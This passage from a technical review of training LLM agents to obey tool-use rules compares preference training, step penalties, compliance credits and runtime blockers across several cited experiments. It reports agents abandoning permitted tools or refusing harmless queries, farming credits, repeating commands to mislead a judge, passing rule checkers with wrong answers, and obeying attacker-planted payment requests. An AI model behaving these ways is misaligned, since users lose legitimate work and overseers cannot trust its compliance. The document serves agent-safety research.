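DPO made the agent more careful but lowered its task success by 16.6 points. Fine-tuning on correct runs improved task success but made the agent less likely to ask before using an unfamiliar tool. Kovalenko and Redchych also tried writing the effect labels into the tool descriptions and renaming some of the tools in training, but this only reduced unconfirmed calls from 24 to 19. This fits the suspicion that an agent associates a rule with the tools it was trained on.

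Kovalenko and Redchych's pairs may have helped less than Yu's for several reasons. Only three of their 18 kinds of mistake concerned safety, and the others included wasted calls, wrong arguments and needless refusals. They also generated many of the mistakes by rule, whereas Yu took them from the agent's own runs. Finally, their agent broke almost no rules in the office by the time preference training began, so the safety pairs had little left to correct, while Yu's agent still had violations in 28.8% of its runs. It seems better to collect violations from the agent that will be trained than to invent them.

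Kovalenko and Redchych's first attempt at training on negative examples also failed. One error was to suppress the whole end of a bad turn, including the closing tag that every correct tool call also needs. The loss on the negative examples went to zero as intended, but with DPO and one other method the agent left 29–68% of its tool calls unclosed. The problem wasn't visible in the training curves and appeared only when they ran the agent on held-out tasks.

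### When to use recorded runs

Yu did not optimise the additive reward or train the agent online against the checker, and he leaves both as open questions. His results therefore don't show whether a live path penalty would have worked better or worse on the same rules.

The nearest comparison comes from mathematics. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems with checkable answers and varied how often they refreshed the recorded responses:

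| Training | Accuracy on the Math500 test |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4% |
| DPO, all responses recorded before training | 53.7% |
| DPO, new responses every 100 updates | 58.9% |
| DPO, new responses at every update | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 58.1% |

DPO matched GRPO when the recordings were reasonably fresh, so its disadvantage came from old data rather than from the method. With a learned reward model on open-ended requests, training was too unstable when the recordings were refreshed every 100 updates, so Lanchantin and colleagues used intervals of 5 or 10. These were single answers scored for quality, so the comparison doesn't directly measure violations in long runs. But it is a good reason to repeat PVST in rounds, recording the newly trained agent and rebuilding the pairs each time. Fresh recordings would also include any new kind of violation the agent had learned. Yu's AgentDojo result comes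 from a single round.

Recorded runs suit a developer who already has logs from an agent that sometimes succeeds without breaking rules, or when an agent's tools are too slow or risky to run throughout training. People can also read every pair before training and delete those the checker got wrong. Yu trained only small add-on sets of weights, as did Kovalenko and Redchych, whose preference-training runs each took at most four hours on one GPU.

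Live reinforcement learning is better when clean successes are too rare to form pairs, or when the agent still has to learn how to do the task. It can also use the number of violations, whereas PVST's pairs treat a run with one forbidden call the same as a run with ten. Recorded runs are a poor choice when nearly every run with a violation also fails the task and the task requires the forbidden calls, as with Yu's airline agent, which stopped making changes.

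A developer can also combine live rewards with training on recorded runs. Liu trained a financial agent with live penalties on rules that a program could check, and then with DPO on rules that it couldn't, such as the ban on implied investment recommendations. For 2,500 sensitive queries, compliance officers compared the agent's answers, producing 2,038 preference pairs. The resulting agent refused too readily on 8% of queries. Liu reduced this to 1.5% by raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 and adding about 300 pairs that ranked a helpful answer above an overcautious one.

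## Keeping the agent from avoiding its task

An agent can avoid every penalty by never making the calls that the rules cover. This is a common side effect of penalties, and Liu's financial agent showed a mild form of it by refusing too many harmless queries.

Avoidance takes two forms. In the inaction trap, the agent stops acting. A refund agent might greet the customer and then end the conversation. In tool abandonment, the agent keeps working but stops using any tool that a rule restricts, even when the rule allows it. The refund agent would look up orders and answer questions but never issue a refund, even to a customer who had just agreed to one. Both bring the violation count to zero, so a developer who tracks only violations could mistake either for success.

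### The inaction trap

Li and Shi studied inaction with Lean, a language in which a program checks each step of a mathematical proof. The model proposes a step, and Lean either accepts it or returns an error. They trained Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on five signals with three seeds each. Before training, they wrote down the easiest way to exploit each signal.

| Training signal | Seeds that kept proving theorems |
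|---|---|
| Credit for any valid step | 3 of 3 |
| Credit for steps that reduce what is left to prove | 3 of 3 |
| The same progress credit, paid only if the proof succeeds | 3 of 3 |
| Penalty for steps that cause an error, with no outcome reward | 0 of 3 |
| Penalty for errors plus a credit | 1 of 3 |

With the penalty alone, success fell to nearly zero on every seed. The model could avoid errors by attempting no steps, and nothing in the reward favoured finishing a proof.

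The last row qualifies Li and Shi's advice to pair each penalty with a compliance credit. Training with both collapsed on two seeds and reached 100% success on the third, while training with credits but no penalty never collapsed. Li and Shi don't say whether the paired runs also had an outcome reward. If they didn't, the result means that a credit can't replace the outcome reward. If they did, training can fail even with a penalty, a credit and an outcome reward together when the penalty is badly chosen.

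This penalty was a poor choice because failed steps are a normal part of finding a proof, and penalising them discourages the search. An agent penalised for unconfirmed refunds can still succeed by asking for confirmation first. The experiment is therefore good evidence against training on a penalty alone, but weaker evidence about penalties for rules that an agent can follow while doing its job.

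An outcome reward doesn't always prevent the trap, as the collapse under generic ordering rules on Li and Shi's airline tasks showed.

### Giving up the guarded tools

Yu's preference training marked recorded runs that contained a violation as rejected, which led the agent to abandon its tools. The table compares calls per 100 runs before and after this training, on held-out tasks under attack. The rule checker classified each call as forbidden or permitted.

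| Tool | Guarded by a rule? | Forbidden calls, before → after | Permitted calls, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: send money | Yes | 91.1 → 0.0 | 24.4 → 2.2 |
| Travel: create calendar event | Yes | 21.4 → 0.0 | 16.7 → 0.0 |
| Office: create calendar event | Yes | 25.8 → 8.6 | 3.2 → 0.0 |
| Office: create file | No | 0.0 → 0.0 | 8.4 → 8.0 |
| Office: append to file | No | 0.0 → 0.0 | 9.0 → 8.0 |

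The agent used unguarded tools about as often as before, so it had learned to avoid particular tools rather than to be passive in general.

On the bank tasks, permitted payments fell from 11 to 1 across 45 runs. But the checker permits payments to anyone in the account history, including some that an attacker requested, so part of the drop may come from the agent rightly declining the attacker's requests. Success on bank tasks that require a write stayed at 25%.

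Both held-out travel tasks that need a write require a calendar event, and success on them fell from 9 of 14 runs (64.3%) to none. Average success on write tasks across all three settings barely changed, from 21.5% to 21.1%, because gains in the office setting offset the travel losses.

On the τ² airline tasks, the agent made 0.78 writes per conversation before preference training and none in 60 conversations after it. Its success rate fell from 40.0% to 31.7%, which was still higher than the original untrained model's 21.7%. The untrained model had made 3.2 writes per conversation, most of which violated the rules.

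Yu attributes this failure to the rejected runs, which mostly contained the writes that the tasks required. A control that rejected failed runs without using the checker also made fewer writes, 0.40 per conversation. So training against failures alone discouraged writes, and selecting failures with violations discouraged them further.

#### Why the agent generalises to the whole tool

If every refund in the training data lacks the customer's confirmation, training gives the agent no reason to learn "never refund without confirmation" rather than "never refund". The agent needs to see both permitted and forbidden refunds to learn the difference.

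Yu used 41 matched situations to test whether the agent could tell permitted calls from forbidden ones. In each, the same conversation could continue with either kind of call to a guarded tool. After training, the agent made none of the forbidden calls, down from 56.1%, and 24.4% of the permitted ones, up from 19.5%. All ten permitted calls it made were payments or emails. It never reserved a hotel or created a calendar event, whether permitted or not.

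So the agent had learned when to call some tools but had stopped calling others. Thirteen of the 41 conversations also appeared in its rejected training runs, which makes the result for forbidden calls look somewhat better than it would on new conversations. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, also made no forbidden calls in this test, and none of its test conversations appeared in its rejected runs. But preference training reduced that model's success on the held-out tasks from 48.6% to 38.0%.

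#### Avoiding tools without an explicit penalty

An agent can learn to avoid tools even when no score is negative. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, trained a model to score each tool call from 0 to 1 according to whether the call was necessary and well made. They used the scores to train agents that search for information or write code. When they normalised the scores over all the calls in a group of attempts, the agent learned to make fewer calls instead of better ones.

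Normalisation turns a low positive score into a penalty. If first searches average 0.9 and second searches average 0.5, with equally many of each, the overall average is 0.7. A typical second search then gets a negative advantage, even if the question needs it. The agent can avoid this penalty by answering after one search.

Ma and colleagues instead compared each call only with calls on the same turn in other attempts, which raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5%. They also found that scoring calls for necessity but not quality reduced the number of calls.

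The equivalent for a rule checker would be to compare refunds only with other refunds. Look-ups almost never break a rule, so every refund looks bad compared with them. But if every refund in the group is unconfirmed, they all score the same and the penalty disappears.

### Keep success as the main reward

The outcome reward is the basic protection against inaction because it gives the agent a reason to act. When Li and Shi added a penalty for destructive commands to the outcome reward on TerminalBench, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

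An agent can stop deleting directories and still run other commands, so avoiding violations doesn't require inaction. A developer might still have expected inaction here from the earlier arithmetic on λ, because the agent succeeded rarely and broke rules often.

This remedy requires tasks that the agent can sometimes solve and a success check that doesn't reward inaction too often. Tasks whose correct answer is "change nothing" are useful because a real agent must sometimes decline a request, but they shouldn't make up so much of the training set that declining everything becomes a good strategy.

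### Credit the required action

A compliance credit can help when the outcome gives no signal. Suppose three refund attempts all fail. One issues an unconfirmed refund, one asks for confirmation and one does nothing. With λ = 0.3 and no credit, they score −0.3, 0 and 0, so asking scores no better than doing nothing. A credit of 0.1 for asking raises that attempt above the other two.

On Li and Shi's chains of file operations, removing the credit left more training iterations without a useful update and lowered the agent's final success rate. In another comparison, on varied administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained with the penalty but without credits or demonstrations were not reliably both successful and compliant. Because both remedies were missing, this comparison can't isolate the credit's contribution.

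The drawback of giving credit for individual actions is that an agent can repeat them just to collect the credit. At 0.1 per question, asking the customer ten questions earns as much as solving the task. Li and Shi limit this by giving credit only when an action meets an outstanding requirement, but an agent may be able to create new requirements. For example, if each file edit requires a test, the agent can keep editing and testing without solving the task.

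#### The case for penalties alone

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to repair software and carry out tasks in a terminal. It gives no positive reward for individual tool calls. The agent gets a reward of 1 or −1 for the outcome, and another of 1 or −1 for each stage of its plan, such as reproducing a bug or testing a fix. A language model helps judge these stages, and an agent can mislead it by repeating a test command to look persistent.

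To prevent this, six programmed rules penalise the following:

- running the same command a third time in a row;
- running commands that do nothing, such as waiting;
- printing fixed text from the command line;
- running a script that only prints fixed text;
- taking a step without any tool call, unless it is the last step;
- rerunning a command when nothing has changed since the previous run.

For a step with outcome $\alpha$ and stage reward $\beta$, the reward before any penalty is $\alpha + 0.5\beta$ if the attempt succeeds and $\alpha + 0.2\beta$ if it fails. A flagged step gets that reward or −1, whichever is lower:

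| Attempt | Stage | Ordinary step | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Completed | 1.5 | −1 |
| Succeeds | Not completed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fails | Completed | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fails | Not completed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The penalty is large in successful attempts and small or absent in failed ones, so an agent that is failing has little reason to stop trying. Wang and colleagues also apply the stage rewards and penalties only when every attempt in the group fails or at least 75% succeed, and use the outcome alone in other groups. This restriction is reasonable for discouraging wasted steps, but it would leave many unconfirmed refunds unpenalised.

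In a short training run with Qwen-3.5-9B, removing the tool-call penalties lowered the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs the model solved from 56.0% to 49.4%. Without the penalties, the agent repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the fully trained one. The penalties almost eliminated this repetition. After full training, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 64.2% of the bugs, up from 44.0%, and a 27-billion-parameter model improved from 69.6% to 77.3% on a newer version of TerminalBench. Those gains come from the whole system, including the stage rewards.

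These results show that an agent can stay active and capable under step-level penalties. The stage rewards also gave it a positive path signal, so the results don't show that penalties work without one. And the six rules target filler, which an agent can drop without giving up a useful tool. The rule against steps without a tool call even discourages one kind of inaction, although it goes against Li and Shi's advice to penalise only actions.

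The agents in the two papers also had different success rates at the start of training. Wang and colleagues' smaller model could already solve 44% of the benchmark's bugs, so training had many successes to reinforce. Li and Shi's agents often started near zero and needed another reward for acting. A developer can reasonably leave out credits if the agent already succeeds fairly often and sometimes takes the required action unprompted. Otherwise, a small credit is worth the risk, provided the agent can earn it only once per requirement and the total per attempt stays well below the reward for success.

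Giving the credit only in successful attempts removes most of the agent's incentive to collect it for its own sake. In the theorem-proving experiment, a progress credit with this condition survived most consistently. But the agent also receives none when every attempt fails, which is when the credit would help most.

### Show the agent a few compliant attempts

A credit can reinforce a behaviour only if the agent tries it. Li and Shi demonstrated this with a hidden precondition. To write to a protected file, the agent first had to read an access-control file and then request access. If it skipped either step, the tool changed nothing but reported that the write had succeeded, so the agent got no error message to learn from.

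The untrained model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its instructions. Training on the outcome alone ended at zero success, as did a method that draws extra attempts to avoid groups with identical outcomes. Adding credits for steps along the way also ended at zero success, because the agent never took the step that would have earned the important credit. Even with credits, 76% of training iterations produced no useful update.

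A single demonstration generated from the rule then raised success on held-out tasks to 100%. After the demonstration, the agent could take the required step, and the rewards could then reinforce it.

Such a large effect depends on the task. One short sequence solved every instance, whereas a refund agent has to handle customers who hesitate, change the amount or refuse. A few demonstrations could teach it to ask, but they could also teach it to use the same words every time or to expect customers to agree. The demonstrations should therefore include a case where the customer declines and the agent makes no refund.

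Demonstrations might also keep the agent from abandoning its tools. A few hand-written runs could have supplied the permitted payments that Yu's bank data lacked, though he didn't test this. Writing a handful of runs takes modest effort, but someone has to check each one against both the policy and the rule checker. If the checker wrongly flags a demonstration, training will reward and penalise the same action.

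### Phase the penalty out, or in

Li and Shi reduce the credits and penalties once the agent follows the rules consistently. On the file-operation chains, keeping them at full strength made the agent overcautious and its attempts longer, and the final success rate was lower. An overcautious refund agent might look up the order three times and ask for confirmation twice.

Phasing out the credit matters less when it measures real progress. In theorem proving with a 4-billion-parameter model, runs that kept the progress credit reached 90% success after 4.4 iterations on average, compared with 5.3 for runs that phased it out. Final success rates were 100% and 99%, respectively.

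Violations may return as a penalty is phased out. If skipping the confirmation raises the chance of success, an outcome reward will start to favour skipping again as λ approaches zero. Removing the credits first and keeping the penalty is safer for such rules. If breaking a rule does not affect the chance of success, the agent has less incentive to start breaking it again, but the reward would not correct it if it did.

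Li and Shi don't test the opposite schedule, which holds λ at zero until the agent succeeds regularly. Under that schedule, the agent practises violations early in training and may have to unlearn them.

### Balance permitted and forbidden uses

Yu's results suggest that giving the agent more permitted uses of each guarded tool is necessary to prevent tool abandonment but may not be enough. The agent abandoned the travel calendar tool even though his recorded runs included 25 permitted uses of it.

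The checker partly explains this, because it wrongly refused the "add an event" request in one of the two held-out travel tasks. When Yu ran the untrained agent with this checker as a blocker, success on the travel write tasks fell from 64.3% to 21.4%. Even an agent that followed the checker perfectly would therefore have failed many of these tasks, but Yu's trained agent failed the rest as well.

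The 25 uses also overstate what the agent saw, because Yu counted them in a pool that includes 994 runs with the blocker on, which were not part of the original training. Yu then rebuilt the preference pairs from the whole pool and capped the rejected examples for each tool at twice its number of permitted uses:

| Result on held-out tasks | Original pairs | Capped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Task success, all settings | 40.0% | 43.9% |
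| Task success, office | 46.0% | 51.8% |
| Task success, travel | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Runs with a violation | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| Successful attacks | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The cap improved overall success with little increase in violations, but the agent still solved no travel task that required a write. The cap also cut the office pairs from 26 to 3, so the agent may have improved on office tasks because it had less preference training on them, rather than because of better balance. Each version was trained only once.

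A count of uses doesn't show whether the examples teach the agent which uses are permitted. If the permitted calendar events come from simple requests and the forbidden ones from long conversations with planted instructions, the agent can learn to react to the conversation's style. Matched examples, like the 41 pairs in Yu's test, differ only in the detail that matters, such as whether the user named the event. Training on such pairs is a sensible next step, though Yu used them only for testing. They take more work to build, and they help only if the checker judges both examples in each pair correctly.

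The position of the cut in a rejected run also seems to matter. In the matched test, the agent made 10 of the 41 permitted calls when Yu cut the rejected runs at the forbidden call, and 7 when he cut them at random. There was only one training run for each kind of cut, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Warning signs during training

Each kind of avoidance shows up in a count that a developer can collect automatically. The examples below come from the experiments described above.

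| Warning sign | Metric | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops making changes | Writes per attempt | Airline: 0.78 → 0 |
| It abandons one tool | Permitted calls per 100 attempts, for each tool and setting | Travel calendar: 16.7 → 0 |
| Easy tasks hide the loss | Success on tasks that require a write, for each setting | Travel: 64.3% → 0%, while the overall figure barely moved |
| Compliance has nothing behind it | Guarded calls, reported beside the violation rate | Airline: no violations in no writes |
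| The agent farms credits or fills time | Credits, repeated commands and total calls per attempt | Repeated commands up 66.8% without the tool-call penalties |
| Attempts become identical | Share of groups in which every attempt gets the same reward | Some of Li and Shi's file-operation runs collapsed to a single repeated output |

The last metric is ambiguous on its own. Identical rewards within a group are a bad sign when success is low, but they also occur when every attempt succeeds without breaking a rule.

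The training loss does not provide such a warning. Four steps into preference training, Yu's airline agent had a loss of 0.44, compared with 0.65 for the control. Its run appeared to be learning faster, even though it would end with no writes.

A developer should record these counts for the untrained agent, then rerun the same held-out tasks about every 50 updates. If permitted calls to any tool fall by half, it is reasonable to pause training and read the transcripts before changing λ. The drop is an improvement if an attacker requested the missing calls, as may be the case for some of the bank payments. If customers requested them, the agent needs more permitted examples or a corrected checker before training continues.

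## Judging the trained agent

After training, the developer has to decide whether the new agent is better than the old one. The violation rate isn't enough to decide this, because an agent can lower it by doing less.

In this invented example, the refund shop tests three agents on the same 100 conversations. The shop owes the customer a refund in 70 of them and owes none in the other 30.

| | Before training | Careful agent | Passive agent |
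|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 45 | 6 | 0 |
| Tasks achieved | 70 | 75 | 30 |
| Clean successes | 45 | 72 | 30 |
| Confirmed refunds | 25 | 45 | 0 |
| Owed refunds that reached the customer | 50 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 70 |

The passive agent has the best violation rate but never does its job. Its 30 clean successes all come from conversations where no refund was due. If 70 of the 100 conversations had been like that, it would have had 70, so even the number of clean successes depends on the mix of tasks.

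### Measures that belong together

For the agent before and after training, a developer should report:

- task success, with separate figures for tasks that need a guarded call and tasks that don't;
- violations per attempt, and the share of attempts with at least one;
- clean successes, the share of attempts with $u = 1$ and $v = 0$;
- permitted and forbidden calls to each guarded tool;
- all of these again for rules and tools that were absent from training.

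ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that use business websites, calls its version of clean success "completion under policy". Papers often give the success rate $s$ and the share of runs with a violation $q$, but not how far the two overlap. The clean success rate $c$ then lies somewhere in this range:

$$\max(0,\ s - q) \le c \le \min(s,\ 1 - q)$$

One of the agents that Yu trained on pairs of recorded runs succeeded in 40.0% of runs and committed a violation in 9.2%, so between 30.8% and 40.0% of its runs were clean successes, meaning successes without a violation. For the untrained agent, the range is 0% to 35.5%. About one in eight of the untrained agent's successes on the training tasks contained a violation, and at that rate about 31% of its test runs would be clean successes. The large drop in violations may therefore have come mostly from failed runs, with a much smaller gain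 in clean successes.

An agent that serves customers also has to succeed consistently. The τ-bench family measures this with pass^k, the chance that $k$ attempts at the same task all succeed. In Yu and colleagues' airline tests, the runtime blocker raised pass^5 from about 20% to about 32%, and its ratio to single-attempt success from 0.51 to 0.67. A developer can also calculate pass^k for clean successes, which would reveal an agent that asks for confirmation in most attempts but not all.

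#### New rules and new tools

A test on "unseen" cases may use new customers, new names for familiar tools, new tools or new rules, and an agent can handle one of these changes but fail on another. In one test, Elkoussy and Perez renamed the tools and their arguments but left the functions unchanged. This can detect an agent that has memorised names, but it doesn't test whether the agent would apply a rule to a tool that does something new.

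It helps to test new tools and new rules separately. In one test, the refund shop could keep the confirmation rule and add a tool for cancelling orders. In another, it could keep the refund tool and add a rule against sending refunds to a different card. When Yu left the office setting out of training, violations there decreased mainly for the tools it shared with the other settings, so a single average would have overstated what the agent had learned about rules.

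#### Comparing like with like

Yu's averages leave out long office runs that exceeded the context limit. Different agents exceeded it on different tasks, so each average covers a slightly different set. Over all the runs each agent finished, success averaged 35.5% before preference training and 39.9% after it. On the 230 cases that every agent finished, success was almost unchanged, at 36.1% before and 36.2% after, but violations still fell from 38.7% to 7.4%.

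Those 230 cases also come from at most 23 user tasks, each repeated with different attacks. An agent that mishandles a task often mishandles it under every attack, so the repeats are not independent. Yu allowed for this by resampling whole tasks when he calculated confidence intervals. For one training run, the violation rate fell by about 33 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 50.

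Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next. In an early test on theorem proving, Li and Shi found that one reward made learning 2.4 times as fast, but the effect reversed when they repeated the identical setup. They then ran five seeds for each main configuration and found a more modest speed-up. Three of the five runs of a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the outcome alone became unstable and stopped early. The other two both reached 100% success, so averaging only the completed runs would have made this method look excellent. Li and Shi count the failures in a separate column.

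### Li and Shi's results on destructive commands

Li and Shi's TerminalBench experiment gives several of these measures. The ± figures are standard deviations across five seeds for each reward.

| | Outcome only | Outcome and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2 ± 7.6% | 9.7 ± 6.0% |
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |

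The drop in violations is far too large to be due to chance. The agent went from roughly one violation per productive action to one per 20. As in the software-repair experiment, some of the rise in productive actions may be a direct result of the reward, if it also gave credit for them.

The paper describes the two success rates as equal, but five seeds are too few to establish that. A rough 95% interval for the penalty's effect runs from a loss of 13 percentage points to a gain of 8. Since the outcome-only agent solved only 12% of the tasks, the data can't rule out that the penalty eliminated most of those successes, but they are just as compatible with a worthwhile gain.

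Clean successes are also unreported, although they can't exceed 9.7% with the penalty. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty can make an incompetent agent less destructive, but it gives little evidence about whether a competent agent would stay competent. Li and Shi call testing a highly capable model an important next step.

#### Simulated tasks

Their simulated administration and customer-service tasks give better evidence on that question, because even the outcome-only agents learned to do the work, although they broke a rule in nearly every attempt. With the full method of penalties, credits and a few demonstrations, nearly 100% of attempts contained no violation and success stayed high. When both rates are near 100%, most attempts must succeed without breaking a rule. The agents took about as many actions as before, and results were similar for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

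The test used new instances of the tasks but the same kinds of rules, so it doesn't measure how the agents would treat a new rule. The rule engine that supplied the penalties also appears to have counted the violations. The number of runs is unclear too, because the heading of the main chart gives three seeds, while its caption and the text give five. Perhaps some model sizes had fewer seeds, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

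Li works for Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes phone calls and manages accounts for its users. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that training can make such agents safe to deploy. None of the experiments used live calls. Li and Shi have published their code, and a rerun by an outside group would be stronger evidence than another result from the same team.

### Elkoussy and Perez's results on procedures

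Elkoussy and Perez tested Qwen3-4B before and after training it on the weighted reward that includes their compliance score:

| Test | Correct answers | Compliance score | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 | 50.5 → 9.1 |
| Training procedures with new numbers | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.564 → 0.850 | 5.1 → 5.0 |
| Procedures absent from training | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 | 6.3 → 5.8 |
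| Renamed tools | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 | 5.2 → 5.7 |

The improvement extends beyond the training examples. On the part of the full benchmark whose procedure and tools had no counterpart in training, correct answers rose from 13.3% to 46.7%.

The report should also include the number of calls, because it can affect compliance. On the full benchmark, the model often cycled through its tools without progress before training, and each pointless cycle could break more constraints on order. Some of the rise in compliance therefore comes from making fewer calls. On the three smaller tests, the runs were about the same length before and after training, so the gains there are better evidence that the model had learned the order of the steps.

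A compliance score of 0.775 is an average of partial scores, so it doesn't mean that 77.5% of runs followed every rule. Every run could have broken at least one.

#### What the compliance term contributed

Elkoussy and Perez didn't train a version on correct answers alone, in either the main comparison or the appendices, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the compliance term. The reward also depended on correct answers and on closeness to a reference run, and on these tasks an agent normally has to make the right calls to get the right answer. Training on correct answers alone might therefore have raised compliance too, although the agent started with so few correct answers that it might have learned very little.

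They argue that because compliance, correct answers and closeness to the reference all improved together, the agent can't be gaming the compliance score with nearly empty runs. That seems right. But the reward included all three, so their joint improvement doesn't show which parts of the reward caused it. Three more training runs would help: one rewarding correct answers alone, one rewarding correct answers and closeness, and one rewarding correct answers and compliance.

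Even then, the experiment wouldn't test an outcome-neutral rule such as the refund shop's confirmation rule. The evidence also comes from one base model and tools that return integers.

One of the procedures got much worse, which the overall average would not have shown. On a small nested loop, correct answers fell from 6 of 7 to 1 of 7, and compliance from 0.956 to 0.560. Elkoussy and Perez say the untrained model had been passing almost vacuously, with short runs that satisfied loose constraints without executing the loop. This could explain its high compliance, but it explains the six correct answers less well, since a model that skips the calls would have to get the right number some other way. With only seven examples, the drop may partly be chance.

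### Checking with rules the agent did not train on

A training checker can overstate the agent's improvement. Suppose an agent commits 100 violations in a test, and the training checker detects 80 of them. After training, the checker detects 4, and the 20 it misses are unchanged. The measured drop is 95%, while the true drop is from 100 to 24, or 76%. If the agent has shifted some of its rule-breaking to violations that the checker misses, the true drop is even smaller.

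The developer therefore needs a second checker for evaluation. Someone who hasn't seen the first checker should write the second from the policy, preferably using different evidence. For the refund shop, the first checker might read tool calls and the second might compare the payment ledger with the customers' messages. The developer must not use the second checker in training, or to choose between versions of the agent. If the developer tries 30 versions and keeps the one that scores best on the second checker, the agent has been selected to satisfy that checker too.

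Yu and colleagues' blocker study has some of this separation, because it used one set of rules to block calls and a larger, hand-written set to count violations. Two sets can still contain the same misreading of the policy, as theirs did on cabin upgrades, so people also have to read transcripts. Their findings can be used to correct the count of clean successes. If the first checker counts 72, and a reader finds a hidden violation in 5 of 50 chosen at random from those, the better estimate is 72 × 0.9, or about 65.

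A high rate of agreement between two checkers can also be misleading. Elkoussy and Perez compared a language-model judge with their rule that every name in an answer must appear in a file the agent had read. The two agreed on 77.6% of answers, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Both rejected most answers, so they agreed often without accepting the same ones.

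#### Keeping the rule while defeating its purpose

A second checker for the same rule can still miss behaviour that follows the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. Yu and colleagues' bank rules, for example, allow payments to any known payee. The blocker stopped every payment to the attacker's account, and the benchmark's attack success rate was 0%. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made the payment the attacker had asked for and sent it to a known payee instead. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140. The rule allows these payments and the benchmark doesn't count them as successful attacks, but the user still loses money to a payment they didn't request.

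The rule about names in answers has a similar gap. An agent can pass by opening a file and giving it as the location of a function that is actually somewhere else. With ordinary instructions, 48.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers passed the rule but were wrong, and 3.4% passed and were right.

To find such behaviour, the developer can write down the harm each rule is meant to prevent, then measure that harm directly. For example, the confirmation rule is meant to stop customers from receiving refunds they would have refused. The developer can ask customers whether they wanted their refunds or, in simulation, give each customer a hidden preference and count the refunds that go against it.

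It also helps to compare, before and after training, behaviour that the rule only just fails to cover. If the shop exempts refunds under £5, a rise in refunds of £4 deserves attention. So does a rise in vague questions that any customer would answer with "yes", or in the use of an unguarded tool that achieves the same result as a guarded one. The transcripts most worth reading are those that pass the checker but look least like the agent's earlier work.

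### Training compared with runtime blocking

The alternative to training is to leave the model alone and block its forbidden calls. Yu and colleagues' blocker cut the share of state-changing calls that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop. The counts behind these rates show what happened to permitted calls:

| Agent and setting | Forbidden calls | Permitted calls |
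|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-26B, airline | 234 → 3 | 119 → 113 |
| gemma-4-26B, shop | 188 → 40 | 423 → 542 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, airline | 359 → 2 | 54 → 26 |

For the first agent, the blocker removed almost all the forbidden airline calls and few permitted ones. In the shop, the agent made more permitted calls than before, probably because it asked for confirmation after a refusal and then repeated the call. Llama made half as many permitted calls with the blocker on, although its task success improved. These counts use the strict reading of confirmation, under which the violation rate fell by a factor of 26 on the airline tasks and 4.5 in the shop. Under the looser reading, it fell by factors of 14 and 2.6.

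#### What blocking costs

A blocker can also block legitimate work. On attack-free tasks in the simulated bank, success fell from 79.2% to 70.8% with Yu and colleagues' blocker, although with 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also tested Progent, a blocker that uses a language model to write new rules for each request. It lowered success to 62.5% and let 5.6% of attacks succeed. Most of those attacks exploited requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't specify an account, so rules based on the request alone couldn't identify the right payee.

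Elkoussy and Perez tried two blockers with seven untrained models on their arithmetic procedures. The milder one refused a call with a warning, but let it through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. Average accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, as large gains in two models outweighed losses in the other five. Gemma-4-31B rose from 50.8% to 91.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 55.6% to 78.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been getting right answers by routes that the procedure didn't allow, and its accuracy fell from 94.4% to 71.1% even though its compliance improved.

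The stricter blocker could end a run after three violations of the same rule, and accuracy fell for all seven models. Stopping a run can also cause harm. For example, if the blocker stops an agent after it has cancelled a customer's old booking but before it makes the new one, the customer has no flight. Elkoussy and Perez warn about this risk, but their experiment couldn't measure it because their integer tools have no lasting effects.

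#### What training costs, and why to use both

Training takes computing time and can make the agent abandon permitted actions. Elkoussy and Perez's small model took about 317 hours to train on one desktop-sized machine. When the company changes its policy, a developer can edit a blocker's rule in minutes, whereas changing a trained habit may require new data and another training run. Training also doesn't guarantee that the agent's next call will follow the rule. But an agent that has learned the rule can choose a compliant route from the start, without the blocker first having to refuse a call.

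Yu tested both together on held-out tasks under attack. The trained agent here is the one from his preference training.

| Agent | Blocker | Task success | Runs with a forbidden attempt | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Off | 35.5% | 37.2% | 12.4% |
| Untrained | On | 32.2% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| Trained | Off | 40.0% | 9.2% | 0.4% |
| Trained | On | 36.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

The share of runs in which the blocker had to intervene fell by more than three quarters with training. The blocker stopped the few attacks that still succeeded after training. It lowered the success rate by about 3 points before training and 4 after, so training didn't reduce this loss. With the blocker on, the trained agent had a somewhat higher success rate than the untrained one, but this result comes from one training run, and the uneven exclusion of long tasks also affects these success rates.

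The case for using both is strongest where a single breach would do serious damage. The trained agent still attempted something forbidden in 8.8% of attacked runs, which is far too often to leave a payment tool unguarded. The blocker's refusals are also worth tracking after deployment, since a rising rate can be a sign that customers, attackers or the agent itself have changed.

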